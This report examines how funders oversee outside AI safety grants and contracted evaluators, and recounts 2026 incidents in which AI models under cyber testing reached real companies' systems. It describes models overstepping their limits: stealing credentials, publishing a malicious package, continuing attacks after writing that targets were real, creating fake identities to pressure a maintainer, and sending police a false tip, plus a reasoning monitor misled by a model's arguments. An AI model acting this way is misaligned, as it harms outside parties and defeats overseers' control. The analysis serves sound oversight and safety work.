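# Overseeing outside AI safety research grants and contracted evaluators

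## Who funds outside AI safety work, and what a funder has to watch for

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways their developers didn't intend. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do much of this research themselves. The rest is outside work, done by universities, nonprofits and specialist firms and often funded by government bodies, foundations or the AI companies. A grantee receives money for research that it designs and runs itself. A contracted evaluator receives money, or access, to test a company's model or review its safety claims, often before the model's release.

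A funder decides which projects go ahead, so it is partly responsible for their effects. In most fields, the main concerns are waste and bad science. A funder of AI safety research also has to ask whether the work itself could hurt people who have nothing to do with it, because some projects deliberately train AI models to misbehave or measure how much a model could help someone planning a biological attack.

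### Where the money comes from

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched a grant programme called the Alignment Project in July 2025. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the programme received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The usual figure for the programme is £27 million, but sources differ on whether that is the amount available or the amount awarded. When the UK government announced the awards in February 2026, it said £27 million would be available. The institute's *The Alignment Project* says slightly more than that has already been awarded, which would make the average grant about £450,000, in a range from £50,000 to £1 million.

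Some of the money is private. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers. OpenAI said its contribution would not influence how the Institute picks projects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with just over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that together received more than $5 million. The Meridian Institute ran the fund at first, and the Forum took over after Meridian announced in 2025 that it was closing down. The same four companies founded the Forum, so the grantees now answer to an association of the firms whose products many of them study.

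Among foundations, the largest sums in the record come from Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million, across 21 research areas. The foundation also supports whole organisations. Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reported a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of people losing control of AI systems. Some foundation money reaches researchers through another organisation. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* describes a regranting programme funded with $12 million from Open Philanthropy. The original funder then relies on the other organisation's oversight as well as on the researcher.

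Companies also give grants independently, and these can be small. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning AI models (training an existing model further on new data). The grants are for research on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter.

The remaining source of funding is contracts for testing. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the European Union's tender for technical help with AI safety at €9,080,000, in six lots. SecureBio (2026) announced that a consortium it belongs to, led by FAR.AI, won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. SecureBio also has a contract with the US government for similar tests. AI companies commission tests of their own models too. OpenAI arranged outside assessments of how well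 GPT-5 could hack, deceive and help plan laboratory work. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company.

### How a grant differs from a contract

Grants and contracts often pay the same people for similar work, but they differ in who chooses the method, who owns the results and what the payer may inspect.

Grant applicants plan their own work, while contractors do a job the buyer has specified. Open Philanthropy published long lists of project ideas but left the design of each study to applicants. In its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission asks for workshops that produce risk scenarios and thresholds, and for new evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission. An academic grantee would expect to publish such tools under their own name.

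A grantee can own its work and still give the funder broad rights over it. Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), the company claims no ownership of the grantee's papers and datasets but takes a permanent licence to use them for any legal purpose, including training its own products. The grantee also needs written approval before publishing work that uses or builds on the company's materials, or that mentions the company. Since the grant consists of credits for the company's own service, that condition probably applies to most of the research.

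The same terms barely cover inspection. They don't give the company a right to examine the grantee's computers or test set-up, or require the grantee to tell the company if something goes wrong. Separate terms cover the use of the company's models, and an institution can sign its own agreement, so the gap may be narrower in practice. The gap is easier to close with a contract, because the buyer can include inspection in what it pays for.

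Tests that an AI company commissions on its own model fit neither pattern well. OpenAI describes its outside testing as open-ended work in which the evaluators apply their own methods. That freedom is justified because a developer that picked the method could pick one its model would pass. The evaluator also inspects the company that pays it, rather than the reverse. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, though not to customer data or the design of the model itself. A company under inspection can easily forget that it also needs to inspect the evaluator's own test machines.

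### Four things that can go wrong

The most familiar failure is misspent money, where a grantee spends the grant on something outside the agreement or doesn't spend it at all. Funders can deal with most of this by checking accounts and invoices and by timing payments. The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, which gives grants of £50,000 to £200,000, pays monthly in arrears once the grantee has filed a report against agreed milestones, according to the institute's *Grants*. Tinker credits avoid much of the problem because grantees can spend them only on Tinker and they expire after twelve months.

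Poor research is harder to spot, because the financial accounts of a worthless study look just like those of a good one. Funders can check for it by having experts judge the plan and then the results. Even experts find this difficult, since the science of testing AI is young. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, says that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that testing several interacting models instead of one adds sources of error. A funder can pay for a careful test and still learn little about how the model will behave outside it.

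The work itself can also cause harm. A model under test may escape its isolated computing environment, as happened in 2026 when models reached real companies' systems, or someone may steal or misuse what a project has built. Suppose a laboratory trains a model to hide its intentions, spends every pound as agreed and writes an excellent paper about it, and then an assistant copies the model to an unprotected server. Neither an auditor nor a peer reviewer would find anything wrong. To catch this in time, the funder has to check the set-up before the work starts and while it runs.

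The last failure is a finding biased towards the funder. Even without lying, an evaluator that hopes for another contract may choose a gentler test or describe an alarming result in softer words. Some funders try to select against this. In a call for research on teenagers and AI, OpenAI (2026) listed among its criteria a project's ability to produce trustworthy findings whether or not they favour AI companies. More supervision by the funder helps with misspending, bad science and accidents, but it can make this problem worse, because the funder is the source of the bias and every extra right to approve staff, scope or wording gives it another chance to influence the result. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator.

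### Which safety research is hazardous

Hazard here means how much harm a project could do to people outside it if it went wrong or someone misused it. Three kinds of safety work are quite hazardous.

Some researchers deliberately train models to misbehave, often by inserting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes an otherwise normal model act harmfully. This is a respectable way to test safety methods. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) compares such models to a medical challenge trial, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine: if today's safety methods can't find or fix a planted fault, they are unlikely to find one that arose by itself. But the RFP asks for backdoors that survive standard safety training and prefers those that trigger competent harmful behaviour. A successful project therefore produces a capable model with a well-hidden fault, and somebody has to keep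 that model secure.

Measuring dangerous capabilities is hazardous for a different reason, which is that the tasks, the successful prompts and the model's answers can all help someone who wants to do harm. To find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a pathogen, testers have to try hard to get that help out of it. The AI Safety Fund's list includes a SecureBio project on whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and a University of Illinois project on the hacking risks of agents that operate a computer.

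Testers also run models with reduced safeguards, without the filters that make the released version refuse dangerous requests, because a test with the filters on mostly measures the filters. Thinking Machines says in its call that fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards can show whether a capability is absent or only suppressed. But during such a test, the usual barrier between a request and a harmful act is gone.

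Most theoretical research carries almost none of this hazard. One Alignment Project grant went to a team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris that is applying the economics of rules and incentives to controlling AI systems. If their models are wrong, the result is a wrong paper. Much work on toy models (small, simplified networks built to understand large ones) is about as safe.

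A funder has to ask what the researchers will build and run, because a project's title usually names its aim, and the hazard lies in the procedure. "Tamper-resistant safety training" sounds purely defensive, but researchers can only find out whether safeguards resist tampering by tampering with them as skilfully as possible. Research on making models forget dangerous virology likewise needs an attacker who tries to recover the knowledge.

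### Why the size of a grant says little about harm

Most of a large research grant usually goes to salaries, which are harmless. The danger in a project comes from the model it uses, the safeguards it removes, the systems it can reach and what it leaves behind, and none of these has to cost much.

The Thinking Machines programme shows the mismatch. It offers grants of up to $50,000, the same order of magnitude as the smallest grants from the UK Institute or Open Philanthropy. Its suggested topics include adversarial fine-tuning to remove safeguards and narrow harmful training that may lead to general misbehaviour. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grants*, applicants send a one-page summary with their CVs, and the company reviews proposals within a week of the deadline. The criteria are relevance, feasibility, the soundness of any measurements, and simplicity, and do not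 include hazard.

In the company's defence, anyone can already download an open-weight model and strip its safeguards, so a grant adds only the skill, computing time and published know-how that the project brings. This is a fair argument for a low hazard rating in many cases, but it has to be made for each project. A proposal to strip the safeguards from a model that is good at biology would need a stronger argument than a proposal about chess.

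The same mismatch between a grant's size and the safety oversight it needs appears within one foundation's portfolio. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth a little over $1 million. A $301,600 grant funds coordination groups among some 130 organisations, which could go badly without endangering anybody. A smaller grant of $200,000 funds tests of how well AI models manipulate people. The mismatch also appears between whole programmes. Open Philanthropy's $40 million call and the £27 million Alignment Project are about the same size, but the foundation marked backdoors and jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards) among its favourite topics and set a high bar for purely conceptual work, while the Institute's cohort draws heavily on mathematics, economics and learning theory. Judging by those descriptions, the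 two programmes need quite different amounts of safety oversight.

### Why the funder knows less, and what checking costs

A funder knows less about a project than the people doing it. The grantee's staff know which security setting they switched off for an afternoon, how many times they ran an experiment before it worked, and who still has the password. The funder relies on the proposal and the reports, which the grantee wrote. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. Even honest grantees leave out of their reports whatever seemed unimportant, and sometimes they haven't noticed the thing that matters.

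Funders may be unable to investigate applicants fully before awarding any money. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) describes advising the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another donor to AI safety groups, on which applicants to support. Even after working well beyond the required hours, Mowshowitz could not seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely on rules of thumb. FAR.AI has considered only researchers nominated by established experts, because it lacks the capacity to evaluate more. Nomination saves time, but the funder learns more about a researcher's reputation than about the machine on which the experiment will run.

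An AI company that hires an evaluator knows far more about its model than the evaluator does. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it aims to close that gap. But the evaluator knows far more about its own test environment, and a company will learn of a weakness there only if it asks or the evaluator reports it.

Asking takes time on both sides. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three skilled outside researchers investigated that single incident with the company's cooperation, and they had six days on site in total. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, described as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

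Routine checks take less work, but they add up. A funder that asks each of 60 projects for a monthly report would receive 720 reports a year. If reading one properly takes half a day, that is 360 working days, well over a year of one person's time. A grantee working alone who spends two days writing each report loses about a tenth of the month. Payment in arrears adds another burden, because a small nonprofit has to cover wages before the funder reimburses them. The UK Institute allows one payment in advance, but only in exceptional cases.

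Two days of safety work are worth much more on some projects than on others. A theorist who spends two days on a safety form protects almost nobody, while a team testing a model's hacking skills with its filters off could use that time to confirm that its machines have no route to the open internet.

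## How contracted tests in 2026 reached real companies' systems

Irregular, a firm with offices in Israel and the United States, tests unreleased AI models for security risks. It built a set of hacking tests for AI companies, and from January to July 2026 nobody confirmed that the test machines were cut off from the internet. The machines had been left connected by mistake, and models from four clients, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. In late July, AI agents tried to deceive real software developers during a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which had deliberately switched on internet access.

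### What Irregular was testing

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester hides a piece of information, the flag, on a simulated network and the model has to break in and retrieve it. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models ran with reduced safeguards but kept their safety training. Apart from that training, only the network's isolation was there to keep a model told to hack from reaching real computers.

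Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* details one scenario, in which the model had to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get data out of a live production database. Irregular gave the model a fictional company name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. The engineers who chose the name ran their usual check that no real company or website was using it, but they missed a little-known website with the same name. A model that got stuck inside the simulation could search for the company on the internet, find the real website and attack that instead.

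The open connection was the worse of the two mistakes, because a name clash on a sealed machine would have hurt nobody, and some of the breaches involved no name clash.

Before a release, Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulations on the new model and at least one other for comparison. That leaves little time to inspect each set-up. Haste could explain a setting missed once, but it is a weaker explanation for a connection that models found in January, April, May and July.

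### What Anthropic found in July

Anthropic, a client of Irregular, found the fault before Irregular did. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face during an internal test, not a contracted one. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began to search its transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did in each run. By 24 July it had identified three incidents. The review covered 141,006 runs, and in six of them Anthropic's model, Claude, had gained access to real organisations' systems.

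Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the company with the unlucky name. The model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, it wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, then continued anyway. Anthropic considers the effects of this case the most serious of the three cases.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, including one at a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that company to get further into its systems. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model couldn't reach its simulated target, scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

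On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular and tried to tell the three organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic published its account three days later. Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to make clear that the models had not escaped. Claude used a connection that was already open, whereas OpenAI's agents had needed a previously unknown software flaw to get out.

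Anthropic gave two explanations for that connection, and they don't quite fit together. It blamed a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, which suggests that the two had different ideas of how the machines should work. It also wrote that neither company knew about the misconfiguration, which suggests that they agreed on the set-up but nobody checked it. Irregular's account is compatible with either explanation. The firm says it made internet access available unintentionally, but also that realistic tests sometimes need controlled access, and that it wants a clearer process for agreeing each set-up with its clients.

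### Three more clients

Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's, then found and used credentials to operate the site. OpenAI took these details from Irregular's investigation, which was still going on, and gave no date for the test.

Meta confirmed its case, which involved the model Muse Spark, on 5 August. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Meta told Gizmodo that it had learned of the breach from Irregular and would publish a full retrospective once it had the facts.

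Reporters then asked Irregular whether any other clients had the same problem, but it declined to answer, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. At least one other client, Google, did. In May, its Gemini model had broken into three companies during an Irregular test, once by guessing passwords and twice by using publicly exposed credentials. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that Irregular alerted Google in late July and that Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked about it in September.

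Google's reason was that the model had done no damage and had stopped when it recognised the mistake. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. The comparison is weak because a company that runs a bug bounty invites the attack and sets the rules, and these three companies had invited nobody. Google did make sure the companies knew about the episode, according to Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

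Anthropic has now reported four breaches, Google three, and OpenAI and Meta one each, for a total of nine. Irregular says that models from a few of its clients targeted the same real domain. One small company was therefore apparently a victim several times, and there may be fewer than nine victims.

### What the first search missed

Anthropic found its fourth case, which dated from January, while assembling transcripts in August for METR, the nonprofit evaluator it had asked to investigate. Its staff came across a batch that their search had missed, from runs that also had internet access. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had disabled its own simulated target by mistake and tried to end the task, but a flaw in the set-up prevented it. The model then broke into an outside system, gained administrator-level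 access and read one person's private information. It stopped only when it ran out of computing budget.

Anthropic says in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it relied on an AI agent for the July search because there was so much material and it wanted to disclose quickly. The figure of 141,006 counted the runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet, and it left out the January run. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* starts from the same difficulty, whether an evaluator that discovers a faulty configuration months later can tell a client which runs used it. A reliable record of those runs would have given Anthropic a list to work from.

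Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, which Claude then read. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

That is much better evidence than the July search gave, though four known cases are a small test of a search this size. Using a model as the reader also calls for some caution. In the same assessment, Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' written reasoning and found it would have missed the Mythos 5 breach, because the monitor accepted the model's arguments that the environment was simulated.

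In October Anthropic reported several less serious cases, which The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* summarises from Bloomberg. Claude models had sent the police a false tip about a murder and filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department website. Anthropic said the real effects were minimal.

### The UK AI Security Institute's own incident

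UK AISI was comparing two simulated networks and ran seven models on them 122 times in all. It let the agents use the internet to download tools, as a real attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters. Its *Incident Report* describes both choices as common practice at the time.

On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes and shut everything down within an hour. A review of all 122 runs found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, spread across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

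In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to real people, and left public notes that other agents later found and used. The Institute found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert.

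After its July review, Anthropic thought Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. According to OpenAI, the Institute's prompt in this incident identified the networks that agents could attack and listed several systems as off limits, but gave no rules for using the internet. Agents still went outside the permitted networks. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt had led them to think that no legitimate solution existed, but they also misbehaved in runs where their instructions were correct. A clear statement of scope probably helps, but it would be unwise to rely on one.

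The Institute also admitted that it had been slow to revisit an old judgement about the risk of internet access. It paused its most dangerous cyber tests and could resume most of its work by the start of October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Who knew what, and when

The table sets the cases side by side. "Undisclosed" means that the company has given no date.

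| Case | Who set up the test | What they assumed | Time unnoticed | Who found it, and how | Who learned of it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents (earliest in April) | Irregular built the environment; Anthropic wrote the prompt | Anthropic thought there was no internet access; Irregular calls the access unintentional | Up to about three months | Anthropic, by searching old transcripts | Irregular and two victims on 27 July; the public on 30 July |
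| Anthropic, fourth incident (January) | As above | As above | About seven months | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for METR | The victim and the public by 9 September |
| OpenAI | Irregular | The test was meant to be isolated | Undisclosed | Irregular, after Anthropic's warning | OpenAI on 29 July; the public on 4 August |
| Meta | Irregular | Meta calls the access inadvertent | Undisclosed | Irregular | Meta in late July; the public on 5 August |
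| Google (May) | Irregular | The test was meant to be isolated | About two months | Irregular | Google in late July; the public on 18 September |
| UK AISI (25–28 July) | UK AISI | Agents would use the internet only to download tools | Three days | Its security team, from unusual outgoing traffic | OpenAI on 3 August; GitHub, which hosted the project, before publication; the public on 4 August |

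None of Irregular's clients noticed a breach while a test was running. Anthropic had evidence of its January breach in its files for about seven months, and of its April breach for about three, but nobody read it until another company's accident prompted them to. OpenAI, Meta and Google learned what their models had done only after Anthropic warned Irregular, their shared evaluator.

The public package library's logs give a fairly exact timeline for the malicious package. In *The recent Anthropic security incident*, Hakan (2026) dates the upload to 18 July and finds that the library's security systems quarantined the package within 18 minutes, whereas Anthropic had said it was available for roughly an hour. Anthropic took another six days to find out where the package had come from.

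The Institute did much better, though luck played a part. Its general security monitoring raised an alarm because one agent had routed its traffic through an anonymity network. An agent that made ordinary connections might have continued for longer.

### Irregular's defence and its critics

Irregular's main defence is that the breaches were rare and hard to detect. It says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. The logs of a hacking test are full of attacks anyway, so ordinary security software flags nearly everything, and there are far too many logs for people to read.

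The figure is plausible, since six breaches in Anthropic's 141,006 runs is about 1 in 23,500. But a firm that runs thousands of simulations before each release could see even a 1-in-10,000 event every few releases, and each time the victim would be somebody outside the test. The rate also depends heavily on the task. In one hard exercise where every agent had internet access, the Institute saw unsanctioned actions in 1 run in 12, and in 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Irregular's total presumably includes many runs in which the model found its simulated target and had no reason to look elsewhere.

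The firm also disabled the faulty test, reviewed the logs and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that it cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new process. Semafor's outside experts disagreed about how forgivable the lapse was. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called keeping models off the internet a matter of basic control. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the rival testing firm Gray Swan, thought that evaluators could follow every best practice and still need new ones. Mittelsteadt is more convincing about these breaches, since Irregular itself says that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind. Fredrikson's point fits the Hugging Face break-in more closely.

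Irregular's public account has drawn harsher criticism than the mistake did. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, security specialists complain that the firm gave no incident total or dates and named nobody responsible for the fixes. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". He also counted three explanations of the name clash: a human oversight, a domain too obscure to find, and the general risk that someone registers a matching domain later. Only the last would call for Irregular's proposed remedy of checking names again before every run.

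Irregular's account conflicts with its clients' disclosures on two other points. Irregular says the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic says its three July incidents each involved a different scenario. Irregular also says it timed its post to follow public comments from all relevant customers, but the post came out in August, and Google, which had known since late July, made no public comment until September.

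One of the complaints looks unfair. The Record wrote that Irregular had not said whether it notified the victims. Irregular said twice in its post that it had, although it didn't say when or how.

### How the other disclosures compare

The Institute gave the fullest first account. Within a week of the alarm, it named the models, counted the actions, explained its own errors and promised an outside review.

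Anthropic was almost as quick, and it was Irregular's only client to find its own case. It also gave enough detail for outsiders to check. A member of an online group that looks for traces of unsupervised AI agents identified the malicious package with the help of AI. Hakan then confirmed the match in public records, using Anthropic's July post, which said that the package was available for about an hour and that few people had downloaded it. Hakan found 19 downloads, while Anthropic had reported 15 affected systems, but the two numbers measure slightly different things. Anthropic later published the 1,022-page transcript of that run.

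OpenAI was prompt but brief, and largely passed on what Irregular had told it. Google's seven weeks of silence are the hardest to defend. Other companies could have used the information in August, when they were trying to work out how far the problem had spread, and outsiders could not test Google's view that its model had behaved well.

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic called the breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its models had been told they had no internet access, so they mistook real systems for part of the test. Anthropic added that its newest model had stopped when it realised the systems were real, which might mean that models were improving.

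By 31 August, Anthropic had identified two faults in the models themselves in addition to the operational one, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, which also covers the company's new rules for outside testers. The September assessment called these faults biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm for the sake of the task. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have used what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

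The new explanation rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcripts, changed the evidence it saw and observed what it did next. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the history of the run were much more likely to judge that it came from a real system.

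The experiments also cast doubt on most of the encouraging results from July. When researchers reran the unreleased model that had stopped by itself, it usually kept attacking, so the original stop may have been luck. This also weakens Google's defence. Gemini stopped in all three runs, but without similar reruns nobody can say how reliable that result is. Opus 4.7 looked somewhat better in one respect, because it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

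The Institute reached similar conclusions about Mythos 5 from its own incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated copies of the test, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its human targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though less prominently. The Institute has no commercial stake in Claude, so its agreement with Anthropic's revised account makes that account considerably more credible.

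None of this excuses the open connection. Anthropic still thinks, surely correctly, that the four breaches would not have happened if the machines had been offline. But people can now expect less protection from the model when isolation fails. In July, it seemed that a model that knew the truth would probably stop. In Anthropic's later simulation of the Mythos 5 breach, that model took a seriously harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

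METR's investigation should provide an outside check on the Claude breaches, but by early December it did not appear to have published any findings on them. Anthropic had signed an agreement by 9 September for an initial eight weeks, and said METR could have as long as it needed. The agreement lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the breaches and allows staff to give it confidential information. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic covered how far AI is speeding up the company's own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from the hacking inquiry. The Institute also wants METR to review its incident, and in August the two were still settling the scope.

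## Scoring the risk of a project before funding it

An assessor who judged Irregular by its experience and client list would probably have called it a safe choice, even though the work it was doing was dangerous. To notice this before it pays, a funder has to rate the project as well as the organisation, and the rating has to take little enough effort that the funder can do it for every proposal it might fund.

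Funders of biology research have the same problem, because a modest grant can pay for work on a dangerous virus. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out a procedure for them in its *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*. The funder quickly screens every shortlisted proposal, assesses the flagged ones in detail, and then sets conditions or refuses the grant.

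### How the biological procedure works

The screen comes after scientific review, so the funder doesn't assess the risks of proposals it would reject anyway. The funder first checks whether the work is entirely in silico (done on computers, with no laboratory work). If there is laboratory work, the funder checks whether it involves a pathogen known to be able to cause an epidemic, a change that would make a biological agent more harmful, or an agent whose capacity for large-scale harm is unknown. If any of these applies, the proposal goes to the detailed assessment. If none does, it gets only the ordinary safety and ethics checks.

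In the detailed assessment, the funder judges the size of a possible harm separately from its probability. To judge size, it asks whether the research could help a pathogen spread, resist treatment or escape detection, and whether someone could reuse the methods to hurt people. To judge probability, it looks at the planned procedures (infected animals and large volumes both add risk), the laboratory's safety classification, the expertise of the safety staff and the institution's record. It considers the organisation only once the work has raised a concern.

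NTI then has the funder weigh risk against benefit. The funder asks whether a safer experiment could produce similar knowledge. For example, researchers might disable parts of a virus and see which abilities it loses, instead of making it more transmissible. The funder also asks whether spending the same money on vaccine development could achieve as much for public health. Research that might cause widespread harm should go ahead only if the applicant can show that the team will work safely and has minimised the remaining risk, that substantial public health benefits are likely in the near term, and that no safer research would achieve the same ends.

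If the funder still wants to proceed, it checks whether the laboratory meets recognised standards, whether a qualified biosafety officer has approved the proposal, and whether the budget covers safety. It also checks for plans to review sensitive results before publication, and to pause work and notify the funder if something unexpected and dangerous turns up. The funder need not refuse a project that lacks one of these safeguards, and NTI suggests offering guidance or money to add it. But if a critical risk remains, the work should not proceed.

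NTI's guidance does not yet cover research done entirely on computers, which includes nearly all AI safety research. NTI says its instructions for this in silico work are "still under development", and for now it refers funders to any other guidelines they have. It also excludes AI-enabled biological design that could lead to physical products, for which it plans a separate framework. The screening of a typical AI safety project would therefore end at the first question without a rating. An AI safety funder can use the same sequence but has to write its own questions. NTI reports no results from funders that have used the procedure, so the case for using it rests on its logic.

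### What US grant rules assess instead

US federal rules start with the risk posed by the applicant organisation. The eCFR's *Federal agency review of risk posed by applicants* (2 CFR 200.206) requires agencies to check applicants against federal databases and to keep a procedure for assessing their risk. Agencies should consider an applicant's financial stability, management systems, record on earlier awards, audit findings and ability to meet the requirements. They may also consider the size of the award, cybersecurity and the risk associated with the programme.

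The stated purpose of the assessment is to find risks to "the achievement of a project's goals and objectives". This is different from the risk that the project will cause harm. For example, a hacking test can achieve all its goals and still break into a third party's database.

A companion rule, 2 CFR 200.332, covers organisations that pass on some of the federal money they receive, much as FAR.AI does with foundation money. Under eCFR's *Requirements for pass-through entities*, they must evaluate each recipient's risk of fraud and of breaking the terms. They should consider its experience with similar awards, its past audits, the results of any federal monitoring, and whether it has new staff or substantially changed systems. An AI safety funder could extend the check for changed systems to test machines, because an environment rebuilt last month deserves a closer look than one that has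 run unchanged for a year.

In May, the White House budget office proposed changing both rules as part of a rewrite that would turn the text from guidance into binding regulation (OMB, 2026). The law firm Wiley Rein, in *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion To Terminate Awards* (2026), lists the factors the rewrite would add to the review of applicants, which again concern who the applicant is: a history of questionable practices such as plagiarism, affiliation with organisations that break federal law or undermine national security, and compliance with disclosure rules on foreign gifts. The existing text still applies because the White House cannot finalise the rewrite until mid-December, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026).

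*Blank Checks for Black Boxes*, a paper from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, found no AI-specific policies for vetting competitive federal grants. It says that audits of grantees typically concentrate on fraud and financial missteps, and suggests adding an AI risk assessment before the award. FAS was mostly worried about grantees that buy unreliable or intrusive AI, such as housing officials who used a safety grant to buy facial recognition cameras. The assessment would need different questions to identify dangerous experiments.

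The federal rules are reasonably designed for their purpose. They cover grants of every kind, from housing to science, so they look at an organisation's accounts and record, which are about the only things all those grantees have in common. A funder of AI safety work needs to check these too, but it can't use the result to measure danger to outsiders.

### A screen for AI safety proposals

Some AI safety funders already ask applicants about the risks of their projects. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for research on AI and biological threats with grants of $350,000 to $600,000, included ethics among its eight criteria. Applicants had to describe their safety protocols and explain how they would secure sensitive results and how they would identify and manage security-sensitive findings, including unexpected ones. They also had to avoid misleading outside laboratories without the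 laboratories' consent, which could happen in a study of whether a model could trick a laboratory into making something dangerous. The call favoured open release of results but allowed limits if the applicant justified them.

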